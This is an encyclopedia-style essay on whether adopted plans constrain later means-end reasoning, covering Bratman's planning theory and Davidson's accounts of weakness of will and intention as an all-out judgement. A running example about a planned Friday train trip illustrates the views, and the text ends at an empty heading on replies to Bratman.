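# Whether an agent's adopted plans constrain its later means-end reasoning

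## What it means for a plan to constrain later reasoning

In the philosophy of action, a plan is a state of mind in which a person has settled on doing something later, usually with many details still open. Philosophers disagree about what this decision contributes to her later thinking, both about how to carry out the plan and about whatever else comes up in the meantime. Some hold that the decision governs that thinking and should survive at least some new information. Others treat it as a record of what she thought best, or expected to do, when she made it. The dispute has run through work on weakness of will, practical reasoning and self-knowledge since the 1950s. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have also built programs that keep plans, following a model by the American philosopher Michael Bratman.

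### A train on Friday

Suppose Ruth has spent a week considering whether to visit an old friend in another city. On Monday evening, she decides to take a train there on Friday and stops deliberating. She hasn't bought a ticket or told anyone.

By Tuesday Ruth has stopped asking whether to go and has new questions about how, such as which train to take and who will feed the cat. The answers raise further questions. If the neighbour is to feed the cat, the neighbour needs a key by Thursday night. Philosophers call this means-end reasoning, which is working out what to do to reach an end one already has.

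The decision may also rule out options. On Wednesday, Ruth's brother suggests lunch at her place on Friday. She would enjoy that, but she tells him she will be away, without weighing lunch against the trip.

Bratman discusses a similar case in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to find a way from his hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet a friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing any options. Bratman says existing plans act as a "filter of admissibility" in this way. He then compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, on speed, convenience and cost. He weighs their pros and cons much as he would have without the plans, but he has fewer options to consider.

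Between Monday and Friday, Ruth has a future-directed intention, meaning that she has already settled on doing something later. As McDowell (2011) observes, such an intention comes before the action that carries it out, and that action may never happen, since the person may forget, change her mind or run into some obstacle. To reconsider is to reopen a question that an intention had settled. Ruth reconsiders the trip if she asks on Wednesday whether to make it after all, but not if she only wonders about an earlier train.

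She has bought nothing and promised nothing, which matters because we can see what a decision does by itself only before other reasons to keep it build up. A non-refundable ticket, or a friend who has taken the day off work, would give her new reasons to go, and she could weigh those like any others. Such reasons build up quickly around real plans. Bratman points out that people start settling the details and fitting their other plans around the first one, so reopening it later means undoing much of that work.

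### Judging, predicting, committing

On Monday evening, Ruth may have judged the trip the best use of her Friday, predicted that she would go, or committed herself to going. Two pieces of news on Wednesday help to distinguish these possibilities. A colleague offers her a spare seat at a Friday concert in her own city, which she would enjoy slightly more than the trip, and the rail company warns that it may cancel Friday's trains.

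Suppose first that Ruth has only judged the trip best and, to use invented numbers, values it at 10, a quiet day at home at 8 and the concert at 10.5. Once she considers the concert, she drops the trip, because she was attached to it only by the thought that it was best. Now suppose there is no concert, but she hears the warning about the train. If the company cancels it, she wastes a morning at the station and the day is worth 4. With a 30% chance of cancellation, the trip is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, which is still better than staying home. With a 40% chance, it is worth 7.6, so she stays home. None of these calculations uses her Monday judgement, so she could have forgotten it and reached the same answers. The American philosopher Donald Davidson later wrote that a present intention about the future is "like an interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now knows, a remark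 that Bratman quotes in order to oppose it.

A mere prediction can raise questions and exclude options. If Ruth believes she will be away on Friday, she also has reason to believe that the cat will go hungry unless somebody feeds it and that no lunch will take place at her flat. She can plan around her absence as she would plan around bad weather. So the fact that a decision also raises questions and excludes options doesn't yet show that it is more than a prediction.

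The concert affects Ruth's forecast that she will be on the train only through what she knows about herself. If she usually takes the better offer, she should now doubt that she will go, but if she is stubborn, the forecast stands. The rail company's warning lowers her confidence at once, and she may tell the neighbour not to bother about the key. But the forecast by itself gives her no reason to look up coaches, since she can simply make a different forecast when the first becomes doubtful. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, considers and rejects the idea that intending an end might play a merely predictive part in reasoning about the means to it.

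If Ruth has committed herself, she will normally tell her colleague that she is away without reconsidering, even though a fresh comparison would favour the concert by half a point. Bratman treats this as central to commitment. He argues that it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even when one would reasonably have given it up had one stopped to think again. When a committed Ruth hears the warning about cancellations, she keeps the end and looks for other means, such as taking a coach or travelling on Thursday night. In Bratman's example of the same pattern, someone who intends to hit a target and learns that it is not where she thought will normally change her aim and go on intending to hit it.

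A commitment of this sort is much less binding than an oath. Bratman would say that Ruth must reconsider if she comes to believe that she can't get to the other city at all, because nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they can't do. She need not reconsider if she learns of a further reason for going. An attractive new alternative falls between these two cases. Bratman imagines a man on his way to the theatre who learns that he could hear a string quartet instead. The man has some reason to reconsider, but he may reasonably choose not to. The concert is an alternative of this kind for Ruth. The warning is harder to classify, because "may cancel" leaves it quite possible that she will travel as planned.

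Ruth's response to the concert therefore tends to distinguish commitment from mere judgment, and her response to the threatened cancellation tends to distinguish it from mere prediction. Neither response is conclusive. For example, a Ruth who only compares options would also turn the concert down if she put the trouble of changing her arrangements at more than half a point.

All three descriptions can also be true at once. Most people who commit themselves to a trip think it is a good one and expect to make it. Philosophers disagree about which of these states constrains later reasoning, and whether commitment is anything more than the other two. Davidson came to identify intention with an "all-out" judgement that the act is desirable, while others hold that intending to do something is at least partly believing that one will do it.

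Ties are a problem for the idea that settling on an option means judging it best. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, notes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that they find equally attractive. Suppose Ruth has friends in two cities and would be just as happy to visit either. She can pick one without thinking it the better choice, and the same questions about tickets and cats follow as before.

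### Whether plans do constrain, and whether they ought to

Whether Ruth's decision shapes her thinking on Wednesday is a question about her psychology, separate from whether it is rational for her to let it do so. She might refuse to think about the concert out of pride, or because she finds choosing tiresome. Her plan would then shape her reasoning, but she might still be making a mistake. She might also have every reason to stick to her plans and be very bad at it. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram remarks that mobile phones have accustomed people to rearranging their plans almost minute by minute, so that these are scarcely plans in Bratman's sense.

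The two questions are easy to confuse because the best-known account defines plans partly by the requirements that come with them. Bratman says he explains intention through "a network of regularities and norms", that is, through what people with intentions regularly do and what they are at fault for failing to do. Millgram lists some of the requirements. An adopted plan governs a person's further behaviour, and she needs a special reason to give it up. She must fill in a sketchy plan when the time comes, and her plans must be ones she could carry out together. On this view, someone with no tendency to meet these requirements has no plans, while someone who meets them badly has plans but reasons poorly with them.

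Bratman's argument that plans ought to constrain later reasoning starts from two facts about people. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their future selves. Millgram illustrates how plans save effort with Timna, a student who plans to spend two hours studying for an exam and so doesn't need to consider films, the gym or a shift at the restaurant where she used to work.

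An obvious reply is that an agent should reconsider a plan when doing so would lead to a better choice. Millgram calls the fault of refusing plan-worship, after the old complaint that some utilitarians worship rules, keeping to a rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. The objection has some force against Bratman, since the argument from limited time supports a general habit of leaving plans alone but doesn't obviously support leaving a particular plan alone on a given occasion.

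Tenenbaum goes further and argues that future-directed intentions play no role in the theory of instrumental rationality, the part of the theory of reasoning that deals with pursuing one's ends. On this view, having such an intention creates no special rational requirement. One could accept this and still agree that people constantly form future-directed intentions and let them guide their thinking.

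The normative question also has parts that need separate arguments. One part is whether a person's intentions are consistent at a single time. Bratman observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that a man may rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both. It would be irrational for him to intend both. But a demand for consistency at a single time would still allow Ruth to abandon the trip on Wednesday and plan on the concert instead. Her intentions on Thursday would be consistent, and she could change them again that evening. Whether she ought to keep a plan over time is a separate question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) counts the proposed requirements of persistence among the puzzles that Bratman's theory leaves open.

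### Anscombe's three guises and Davidson's early account

The modern debate began with *Intention* (1957), in which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the subject through three cases. Ruth's week illustrates all three. On Monday, Ruth has an intention for the future. On Friday, she boards the train intentionally, rather than being swept aboard by a crowd, and she does so with the further intention of seeing her friend. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" simply has a different meaning in each case, so philosophers have to explain what the cases have in common.

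She also saw that wording alone doesn't distinguish an intention from a prediction. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction from most students but expresses an intention if the student means to hand in a blank paper as a protest. Anscombe looked to the justification the speaker would offer rather than relying on the intuitive feel of the difference. If Ruth is only predicting that she will be away on Friday and someone asks why, she gives evidence, such as that she always gives in when this friend invites her. If she is committed to going, she gives a reason for going, perhaps that the two of them haven't met since the spring.

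Anscombe took intentional action as the basic case and returned to intentions for the future only in her closing sections, where she held that what she had said about present action applies to them too. Some of her recent followers have developed this into a theory. Michael Thompson holds that to intend something is already to be in the course of doing it, however feebly. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since people say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has done anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry counts it in the theory's favour that it explains commitment, because on this view a person who decides to do something has already begun it. But the entry also notes that some plans need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, and it is hard to see what the planner is in the middle of doing tonight. Even if Ruth has in some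 sense begun by Monday evening, that doesn't settle how readily she should give up her plan.

Bratman reverses Anscombe's order and starts with future-directed intentions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart calls an intention that one has not yet begun to act on a "bare intention". Bratman complains that this term tends to hide the part such intentions play in larger plans.

Davidson's first account had no place for plans. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) he set out to say what it is to act for a reason. The lecture notes by Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, divide his answer into two claims. A person's primary reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and the primary reason causes the action. Ruth wants to see her friend and believes that boarding this train is a way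 to do so, and together the desire and belief cause her to board. According to Davidson, the intention with which she boards requires nothing more. He called the phrase "the intention with which" syncategorematic, meaning that it doesn't name a separate state or event in Ruth. It redescribes what she does in light of what she wants and believes. This account connects two of Anscombe's three guises of intention, acting intentionally and acting with a further intention, while assuming very little.

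It doesn't help with Monday evening, when Ruth hasn't done anything to redescribe. The desire and the belief don't help much on their own either. She had both on Sunday, while she was still deciding, along with a similar pair in favour of staying at home. So the change when she decided wasn't that she came to want to see her friend or learned that a train could take her there.

By 1978 Davidson had come to accept that there is pure intending, as when someone intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. He concluded that if a state of intending can exist before any action, there is no reason to deny that the same state is present when the person acts. On this view, it is also present in the actions that his 1963 account had explained without it.

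## Davidson on weakness of will, 1963 to 1970

In 1963, Davidson argued that reasons cause actions. This naturally suggests that the strongest reasons are the strongest causes. If so, nobody would freely do what she thinks she has less reason to do. Yet people often seem to do this, as when they keep watching television though they think it is high time to start marking papers. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), now the second essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson answers that the judgement on which a person acts can differ from the conclusion she reaches by weighing all her reasons.

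### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson calls an action incontinent if the agent does it intentionally, believes that some alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Other philosophers call such actions akratic, from the Greek for lack of self-control. The puzzle comes from three principles:

- P1. Suppose an agent wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes herself free to do either. Then if she does one of them intentionally, she intentionally does x.
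- P2. If an agent judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.
- P3. There are incontinent actions.

A guest at a party judges that going home would be better than having another drink. By P2, she wants to go home more than she wants the drink. By P1, if she thinks she can do either and does one of them intentionally, she goes home rather than taking the drink. The same reasoning applies to any two actions, so P1 and P2 together seem to rule out incontinent actions, contrary to P3.

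Most philosophers had responded by giving up one of the three. The English moral philosopher R. M. Hare in effect gave up P3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reconstructs him as arguing that to judge that one ought to do something is to accept a command to oneself, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command and then disobeys it when able to obey. Someone who seems to act against her judgement must therefore either be psychologically unable to act on it, as Hare thought Medea was, or mean only that other people would say she ought to act otherwise when she says so herself.

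Davidson thinks this leaves out ordinary cases. He borrows one from J. L. Austin, who imagines a college dinner at which the ice cream is cut into one segment per diner. Austin takes two. He stays calm, as people often do when they give in to temptation, and doesn't lose control of himself or wolf them down. Davidson admits that nobody can prove people ever act against a clear judgement without any hint of compulsion, but he finds it "absolutely certain" that they do.

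P2 looks easier to give up, since people often say they don't want to do what they ought. Davidson suspects that such remarks use one of the words narrowly, so that "ought" means what the community requires or "want" refers only to selfish desires. He concedes that this defence is hard to make conclusive without begging the question. Still, he expects the problem to return as long as some other word can convincingly replace "wants" in both P1 and P2. He wants to keep the view of action behind them, if not their exact wording. On that view, a person acts because she values something and believes that the action will help to bring it about. So he sets out to show that P1, P2 and P3 are consistent.

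### Judgements relative to reasons

Davidson traces the apparent contradiction to a model of practical reasoning he takes from Aristotle. In this model, a man who wants to know the time reasons that any act that tells him the time is desirable, and that looking at his watch will tell him the time. He concludes that looking at his watch is desirable, and he looks.

The model works for the watch because only one consideration is in play. Thomas Aquinas gives an example with two. A man accepts that fornication is unlawful and that pleasure is to be pursued, and he has an opportunity for pleasant fornication. Davidson states the conclusions as comparisons, so that the first principle implies that refraining is better than going ahead, and the second implies the reverse. The man's premises lead him to a contradiction whether he sins or resists. The same thing happens to anyone who must break her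 word to one person or another. So the model fails for ordinary conflicts of reasons, even when no weakness of will is involved.

Davidson finds the same mistake in bad reasoning about the weather, using an example based on work by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. If the barometer falls, it will almost certainly rain, but if the evening sky is red, it almost certainly won't. When the barometer is falling and the sky is red, a forecaster who draws a separate, unqualified conclusion from each rule will predict both rain and no rain. The remedy is to state each conclusion relative to its evidence. Rain is very likely relative to the falling barometer and very unlikely relative to the red sky, and both statements can be true.

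These two statements also don't determine how likely rain is given both signs. Suppose it rained after 80 of 100 falls in the barometer and after 20 of 100 red skies. If ten of those evenings had both signs, it could have rained after all ten or after none. The forecaster has to ask separately what all her evidence supports.

Davidson treats reasons for action in the same way. He takes "Lying is wrong" to mean that an act's being a lie counts towards its being wrong, not that one may conclude outright that the act is wrong if it is a lie. He writes the general form, "relative to reasons r, a is better than b", as pf(a is better than b, r), where "pf" stands for prima facie. One can hold this and also hold that b is better than a relative to other reasons.

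Adding reasons doesn't change the form of the judgement. If e stands for everything the agent holds relevant, her all-things-considered judgement is pf(a is better than b, e), which still states a relation between an act and a body of reasons. Davidson uses "all things considered" to cover only the agent's own principles, beliefs and desires. It doesn't follow from what these support that a simply is better than b, as it would if the phrase meant "in the light of all the truths there are".

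An all-things-considered judgement is conditional, so it doesn't lead to action by itself. Reasoning that stops there is, in Davidson's phrase, "practical only in its subject, not in its issue". To act, an agent must also judge unconditionally that a is better than b (the all-out judgement). All three principles can be true because P1 and P2 together connect action to unconditional judgements, while the definition of incontinence mentions only the all-things-considered judgement.

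### Getting out of bed to brush one's teeth

In Davidson's own example, he is settled in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and at his age they decay slowly. Getting up would spoil his calm and might cost him a good night's sleep. He judges that he would do better to stay where he is, and then he wearily gets up and brushes his teeth. He chose the case partly because he acts from duty in it, so that nobody can mistake weakness of will for choosing pleasure over morality.

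If a is staying in bed and b is getting up to brush, his judgements are these:

1. Relative to the good that brushing does his teeth, b is better than a.
2. Relative to his calm and his sleep, a is better than b.
3. Relative to everything he holds relevant, including the state of his teeth, a is better than b.
4. b is better than a.

He acts on judgement 4, and his reason for it is the good that brushing does. Judgement 4 would contradict an outright judgement that a is better than b, but he never makes that judgement. If he had been continent, he would have made it after judgement 3 and stayed in bed.

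The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a detective to explain the gap after judgement 3. Hercule Poirot may hold that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard did it, since he may want more evidence. The step to an outright conclusion therefore isn't automatic. But the comparison makes the akratic agent, who isn't waiting for anything, look more sensible than he is. He is more like a Poirot who thinks the evidence points to Mustard and concludes that someone else did it.

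Davidson explains how this can happen by separating what causes a judgement from the reason the agent would give for it. Beliefs and values that together support staying in bed may still cause a man to reject it. A psychologist might cite self-deception or lack of imagination. But Davidson holds that the man himself has no reason for following his weaker reason, and so can't fully understand what he is doing.

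Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, describes the akratic agent as acting on a subset of his reasons, as when someone eats a cake because it is delicious, without considering his health, which matters more. Bayne (2003), in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*, objects to describing weakness of will this way. He imagines judging that he should feed a hungry stranger rather than his dog, and then feeding the dog because he likes it better. He argues that liking the dog is no reason to feed the stranger, so it can't belong to the reasons behind his better judgement. But Davidson's e is everything the agent holds relevant, which includes the considerations on both sides, even those that are outweighed. Bayne finds it awkward to count reasons against a conclusion among the reasons for it, but a judgement that left them out would not be relative to all of e.

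### The principle of continence

Davidson says that the man who brushes his teeth is irrational because he breaks a rule that a rational person accepts, the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". The man hasn't contradicted himself, and he hasn't necessarily done anything immoral.

Davidson models his rule for action on a rule for belief that Hempel and Rudolf Carnap defended. This rule, the requirement of total evidence, tells people to believe the hypothesis supported by all their relevant evidence taken together. A forecaster who has seen both the barometer and the sky, but predicts rain from the barometer alone, breaks the requirement even if she is right about what each sign supports. Logic doesn't supply the requirement, just as it doesn't take anyone from judgement 3 to an outright preference for staying in bed. In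 each case, a further rule tells the person which body of reasons to go by. Davidson notes that it is odd to order people to believe something, because they may be unable to believe on command, whereas they can perform an action if they want to.

Davidson's first wording is stronger than he needs. To fault the akratic agent, he only has to forbid acting on one option while judging another better. The version Bayne quotes from Davidson's later essay "Deception and Division" has this negative form.

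Some philosophers deny that it is always irrational to break the principle. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She has little talent for the subject and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. One day she quits on impulse, against her better judgement. Arpaly holds that Emily acts rationally, because her better judgement is only one of her beliefs and quitting fits far more of her beliefs and desires. Defenders of the principle reply that Emily still ignored her own conclusion, however good her reasons for leaving were. Both sides can be right if Emily had good reason to quit but reasoned badly in quitting.

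Ruth spent a week deciding whether to visit her friend. On Davidson's account, even perfect deliberation may not control what she does. She can weigh everything, conclude that the trip is better relative to all of it, and still judge outright that staying home is better.

The principle of continence forbids this because it requires her to do on Friday what she judges best on Friday. It doesn't require her to stick to Monday's plan. If she honestly comes to think on Wednesday that the concert is better, and still thinks so on Friday, continence requires her to go. Davidson notes that someone who decides to do one thing and then does another may be vacillating, but is incontinent only if she still thinks the first thing better when she acts. She can also be incontinent without ever having intended the better act. Holton later reserved the name "weakness of will" for a different failing, giving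 up one's resolutions too readily.

### Acting against an all-out judgement

Davidson allows that people can act against a judgement relative to all their reasons. In "Practical Reasoning and Weakness of the Will" (1979), Bratman considers Sam, who goes further. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he needs a clear head early the next morning. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are plainly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

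Sam seems to have judged outright that abstaining is better. If he has, P1 and P2 imply that he can't be drinking freely and intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* point out that Davidson never commits himself to those principles in exactly the form he gives them, but add that he very likely did think such a case impossible.

A defender of Davidson can fairly reply that people don't say "relative to everything I hold relevant" in ordinary conversation, so Sam's "it would be best to abstain" may express only an all-things-considered judgement. But the defender must also hold that Sam has judged drinking better, which Sam has just denied. Henden (2004), in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, reports this as a common objection, along with the complaint that the account makes weak-willed people too irrational. Someone who believed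 that all the evidence favours a link between smoking and cancer, but concluded that there was none, would seem mad to us, while a party guest who takes another drink does not.

Davidson came to identify intention with the all-out judgement, and a defender could use this to answer the example of Sam. If Sam drinks intentionally, he has judged drinking better in the relevant sense, even if he says otherwise. But "judging better" then seems to mean little more than "intending", and P2 loses much of its appeal as a claim about what people think good.

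Stout (2020), in *Acting against your better judgement*, defends a Davidsonian approach against arguments by John McDowell and adapts it to meet other objections. He proposes that the better judgement is itself unconditional. Sam judges that abstaining is desirable from a certain rational perspective, and he takes that perspective to be the right one. This fits Sam's unqualified way of speaking better than a conditional judgement does. The proposal still depends on a distinction between what is desirable from a perspective and what is simply desirable, and a critic may doubt that Sam draws that distinction when he already thinks the perspective is right.

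Henden changes the other judgement, the one on which the agent acts. He suggests that an intention may contain only the verdict that an act is "action-worthy", meaning good enough to do, with no comparison to other acts. The guest at the party can then think another drink worth having without thinking it better than going home. This also fits Bayne's case, in which he judges it better to feed the stranger but feeds the dog simply because it has a kindly face, a reason that involves no comparison. But Henden also allows comparative verdicts, in which one act is worth doing and the other isn't. A guest who reached such a verdict in favour of the drink would again be judging it better than going home, so the proposal helps most when the verdict behind the weak act contains no comparison.

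Another way out is to accept the contradiction and attribute it to the agent. In *Akratic Action under the Guise of the Good*, Chislenko (2020) explains akratic action by conflicting beliefs. People can act on what they see as good while also believing that they ought not to. Sam would believe both that he should abstain and that he should drink. People do hold conflicting beliefs, and Chislenko needs no special logical form to keep them apart. However, he has to explain why only one of the two counts as Sam's "better" judgement, and why Sam would be so wrong about his own beliefs when he denies thinking it best to drink, and he discusses both problems.

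Bratman believes what Sam says. According to *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative and Akrasia* (2014), Bratman holds that every action rests on a judgement that one has some reason, though not necessarily most reason, to do it. On this view, Sam's thought that he has some reason to drink is enough for him to drink intentionally. Tenenbaum likewise counts Bratman among the philosophers who think people can act against an all-out judgement.

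Bratman wants to keep some connection between evaluation and action. If thinking an act best had no special connection with doing it, he argues, deliberating about what is best would be like deliberating about what is chic, and would matter only to people who happened to care. He is unwilling to accept that consequence to make sense of Sam. People very often settle what to do by settling what is best, though Sam does not do so tonight.

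Hinchman (2009), in *Receptivity and the Will*, distinguishes a break between a person's judgement and her intention from a break between her intention and her action. Sam might think abstaining best but never intend to abstain, or he might intend to abstain and fail to do it. If he can unconditionally judge abstaining best and still intend to drink, then his intention is distinct from his judgement of which act is better.

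## Davidson on intending as an all-out judgement, 1974 to 1985

Davidson came to think that intending to do something later is just judging all-out that it is desirable. He argued for this in "Intending", which he read in Jerusalem in December 1974 and published in 1978. In 1963 he had assumed that intending to act would be easy to explain once one understood acting for a reason. In the introduction to his collected essays, he says he was wrong about this. When he finally worked on the subject, he found intending the hardest to explain of the three forms of intention Anscombe distinguished, and he came to think that the other two depend on it.

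### Why intending needed its own account

The essay opens with someone who intends to build a squirrel house but may never have deliberated about it or decided on it, and may never start building. Davidson calls this pure intending, meaning intending that may occur without any reasoning, action or result. His 1963 account explains acting with an intention as action caused by a desire and a belief, and he valued it because it didn't rely on mysterious acts of will. The account works for a man who is already nailing boards together, but it doesn't cover someone who intends to build and never acts, because there is no action for the desire and belief to cause.

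Davidson argues that the old account can't be kept even for the things people actually do, because acting usually involves the same attitude as pure intending. His example is writing the word "action". While he writes the "a", he already intends to write the "c". He hasn't begun the "c", so his attitude towards it seems no different from the one he may have had before he started writing. Nearly every action takes time and so includes a stretch in which the agent intends something she hasn't yet done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention notes that most later philosophers have followed him in treating intention as a state of mind and explaining intentional action in terms of it.

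Such a state also has to connect Monday's decision with Friday's action. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero borrows the philosopher David Velleman's point that a decision about the future doesn't appear to work like lighting a fuse that later sets off a bomb. In his chapter on Davidson's theory of intention, Ferrero points out that the 1963 account offers nothing better. A desire and a belief might start a long causal chain that ends in Ruth boarding a train, but they wouldn't guide her in between. Davidson's later account does better because the same intention is present before and throughout the action. Ruth sets off because she comes to believe the time has arrived.

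### An act, a belief or a want

Davidson accepts that forming an intention is something a person does, but he says this tells us very little about the state she is in afterwards. It would tell us more if forming an intention were like making oneself a promise or giving oneself an order, but promises and orders depend on special conventions and are normally public. A promise also still binds a person who changes her mind. If Ruth promises a friend that she will visit and then changes her mind, she owes the friend an explanation, whereas if she only intended to visit, she doesn't normally owe one even to herself. Bratman could accept this, because he could say that her fault, if any, is changing her mind too readily.

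Davidson next considers whether intending to do something is believing that one will do it. Against this, he describes a man who writes a will intending to provide for his children, but doubts that he will succeed. His strongest argument is that reasons for doing something aren't the same as evidence that one will do it. A sailor sees a squall coming, wants to keep the boat from capsizing, and believes that reefing the mainsail will prevent it. These are reasons for reefing the sail, but to predict that the sailor will do it, one would need further premises about him, such as that he has noticed the squall and cares about the boat. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, adds an argument that Davidson doesn't give, which is that an unwilling drug addict can believe he will take the drug without intending to.

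Davidson thinks wanting comes closest to intending, because people intend for much the same reasons as they act. He uses the example of a trip to London next week to show that the two differ: he wants to go but doesn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. He concludes that a want corresponds to a prima facie judgement and an intention to an all-out one.

This raises a difficulty about future actions. Someone eating a sweet can judge that particular act, with all its features, but someone who only intends to eat one can judge only acts of a certain kind, because there is no particular act yet. Davidson says it would be mad to hold that any eating of something sweet would be desirable, since a sweet may be poisonous. His solution is that the agent judges in the light of her other beliefs. If she doesn't expect to come across a poisoned sweet, her judgement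 doesn't cover the poisonous cases, and she can judge that any eating of something sweet in the next few minutes would be desirable. If she believes that she can't do the thing at all, she has nothing left to judge desirable, so she can't intend it.

These beliefs are assumptions behind the intention and don't appear in its content. Davidson gives the example of intending to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow. He knows he won't eat it if he isn't hungry, and he isn't certain he will be hungry. Still, he thinks it would be less accurate to say he intends to eat a hearty breakfast if he is hungry, because this leaves out his expectation that he will be. A condition belongs in the intention only when the agent already regards it as a reason. For example, someone who dislikes loud music may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud.

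The new account doesn't cover every way in which people fail to do what they intend. Ferrero asks about someone who judges all-out that she should act at a certain time, sees that the time has come, and does nothing. Davidson explains akrasia as a failure to move from the all-things-considered judgement to the matching all-out one, but this person fails after making both. Davidson could say that she must have dropped the all-out judgement at the last moment. That would mean Ruth could never stay in bed on Friday morning while still intending to catch her train, yet people do seem to do that.

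### The interim report

Davidson compares an intention to an interim report of what kind of action the agent judges desirable, given what she now knows and believes. He says an intention needn't be anything like a resolve or a commitment. If her present view turns out to be wrong, there is in general no reason why she should act as she now intends.

If the rail company cancels every train, nobody thinks Ruth should wait on the platform because she once intended to travel. The dispute is over cases where her view was sound but incomplete, as it was before she heard about the concert. Once she has heard, her report is out of date, and nothing in Davidson's account counts against replacing it.

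On Davidson's view, Ruth's all-out judgement could last all week without further deliberation, just as people go on believing that Paris is in France until something gives them cause to doubt it. So Davidson can explain why Ruth isn't still asking on Tuesday whether to go. He has more trouble explaining why she might reasonably keep to the trip after learning something that counts against it. If her intention is a judgement about what is best, holding it fixed against relevant news looks dogmatic.

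Memory creates a further problem for the comparison. According to *Memory and Commitment to Do*, a person's memory of a commitment can't just be a message from her past self, because it has to let her remember what she is committed to without constantly prompting her to reconsider. The interim report, taken literally, is such a message. On Friday Ruth would learn that the trip had looked best on Monday, and would have to decide how far to trust her earlier self. Davidson can fairly answer that Ruth needn't remember having made the judgement, because she can go on making it, as she goes on believing that Paris is in France. This deals with the memory problem, but it gives her no more reason to resist the concert.

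An all-out judgement can also serve as a premise in reasoning about means. Ruth might reason as follows:

1. Taking the train on Friday is desirable, given everything I believe.
2. I can take it only if I am at the station by nine.
3. So being at the station by nine is desirable.

Suppose Ruth had judged in step 1 only that the trip is desirable in so far as she would see her friend. She could then conclude only that being at the station is desirable in that respect, and it might still be better to stay in bed. Because her judgement in step 1 is in fact all-out, she can drop the qualification in step 3. But she doesn't have to accept the conclusion. If she discovers that the only train leaves at four in the morning, she may give up step 1 instead. The argument also depends on Ruth having settled on one thing to do on Friday, and it is less clear that an all-out judgement can ensure this.

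### The two bookstores

In *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, first published in 1985, Bratman (1999) argues that Davidson's theory faces two serious difficulties. Both arise from a single example, which Ulatowski (2021) reconstructs in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*. Buridan's ass starves between two equally appetising bales of hay because it can't decide which to eat. In his version, Bratman asks what a man intends when he can stop at either of two bookstores but not both, finds them equally attractive, and judges all-out that stopping at one would be just as desirable as stopping at the other.

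The answer depends on what it is to judge an act desirable all-out. Davidson's wording, "This action is desirable", contains no comparison. But he would enjoy going to London and still doesn't intend to go, because he wants other things more. So the judgement must depend partly on the alternatives, and Bratman considers two ways it might.

Suppose that the man intends an act if he judges it at least as desirable as its alternatives. Call the stores A and B. Bratman can then argue:

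1. The man judges stopping at A at least as desirable as the alternatives, so he intends to stop at A.
2. He judges the same of stopping at B, so he intends to stop at B.
3. He has made no mistake in either judgement, so both intentions are rational.
4. If it is rational to intend one thing and rational to intend another at the same time, it is rational to intend both together.
5. So it is rational for him to intend to stop at both stores, which he knows he can't do.

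Step 4 is the principle of agglomeration. The conclusion is especially awkward for Davidson, who holds that nobody can intend what they believe is impossible. Value judgements don't obey a principle of this kind. A diner may think the cheese is at least as good as any other dessert, and think the same of the chocolate cake, without thinking it's a good idea to have both.

Giving up agglomeration would do little to help Davidson with the case of the man and the bookstores. The principle can be doubted, since it is strong and someone with many intentions might reasonably expect that she won't carry them all out. But without it, the man would still intend two acts while knowing that they exclude each other, and he still wouldn't have decided where to go. If he then began to reason about means, he would look up the way to both stores. Saying that he intends whatever he judges good enough to do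 doesn't help either, since he judges both acts good enough.

Suppose instead that he intends an act only if he judges it strictly better than its alternatives. He can't consistently judge each store strictly better than the other, so he no longer intends both. But he doesn't judge either store better, so he intends neither. If he decides on A while still thinking B just as good, he has an intention without the judgement that Davidson says it consists in. People often do this, as Ruth would if she picked one of two friends she would be equally happy to visit.

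Bratman traces both difficulties to an "overly limited conception" of what intentions and plans do in practical reasoning. Davidson describes how a person gets from her reasons to an intention, but says much less about how she uses the intention afterwards. Once the man has decided on store A, he can check when it closes and arrange to meet somebody nearby. He needs to have settled on one store to do this, but he doesn't need to think it is the better one.

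The same gap appears when Ruth's brother suggests lunch at her place on Friday. She could rule lunch out because she believes she will be in another city. But Davidson insists that people can intend things they doubt they will do, and if the trains are unreliable enough, Ruth may have no firm belief that she will be away. She could also compare lunch with the trip and judge the trip better, but then she repeats some of the reasoning that her decision was supposed to save her. Ferrero similarly objects that Davidson explains how incompatible options drop out while a person is deciding, but not how an intention, once formed, shapes her later deliberation.

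### Replies to Bratman

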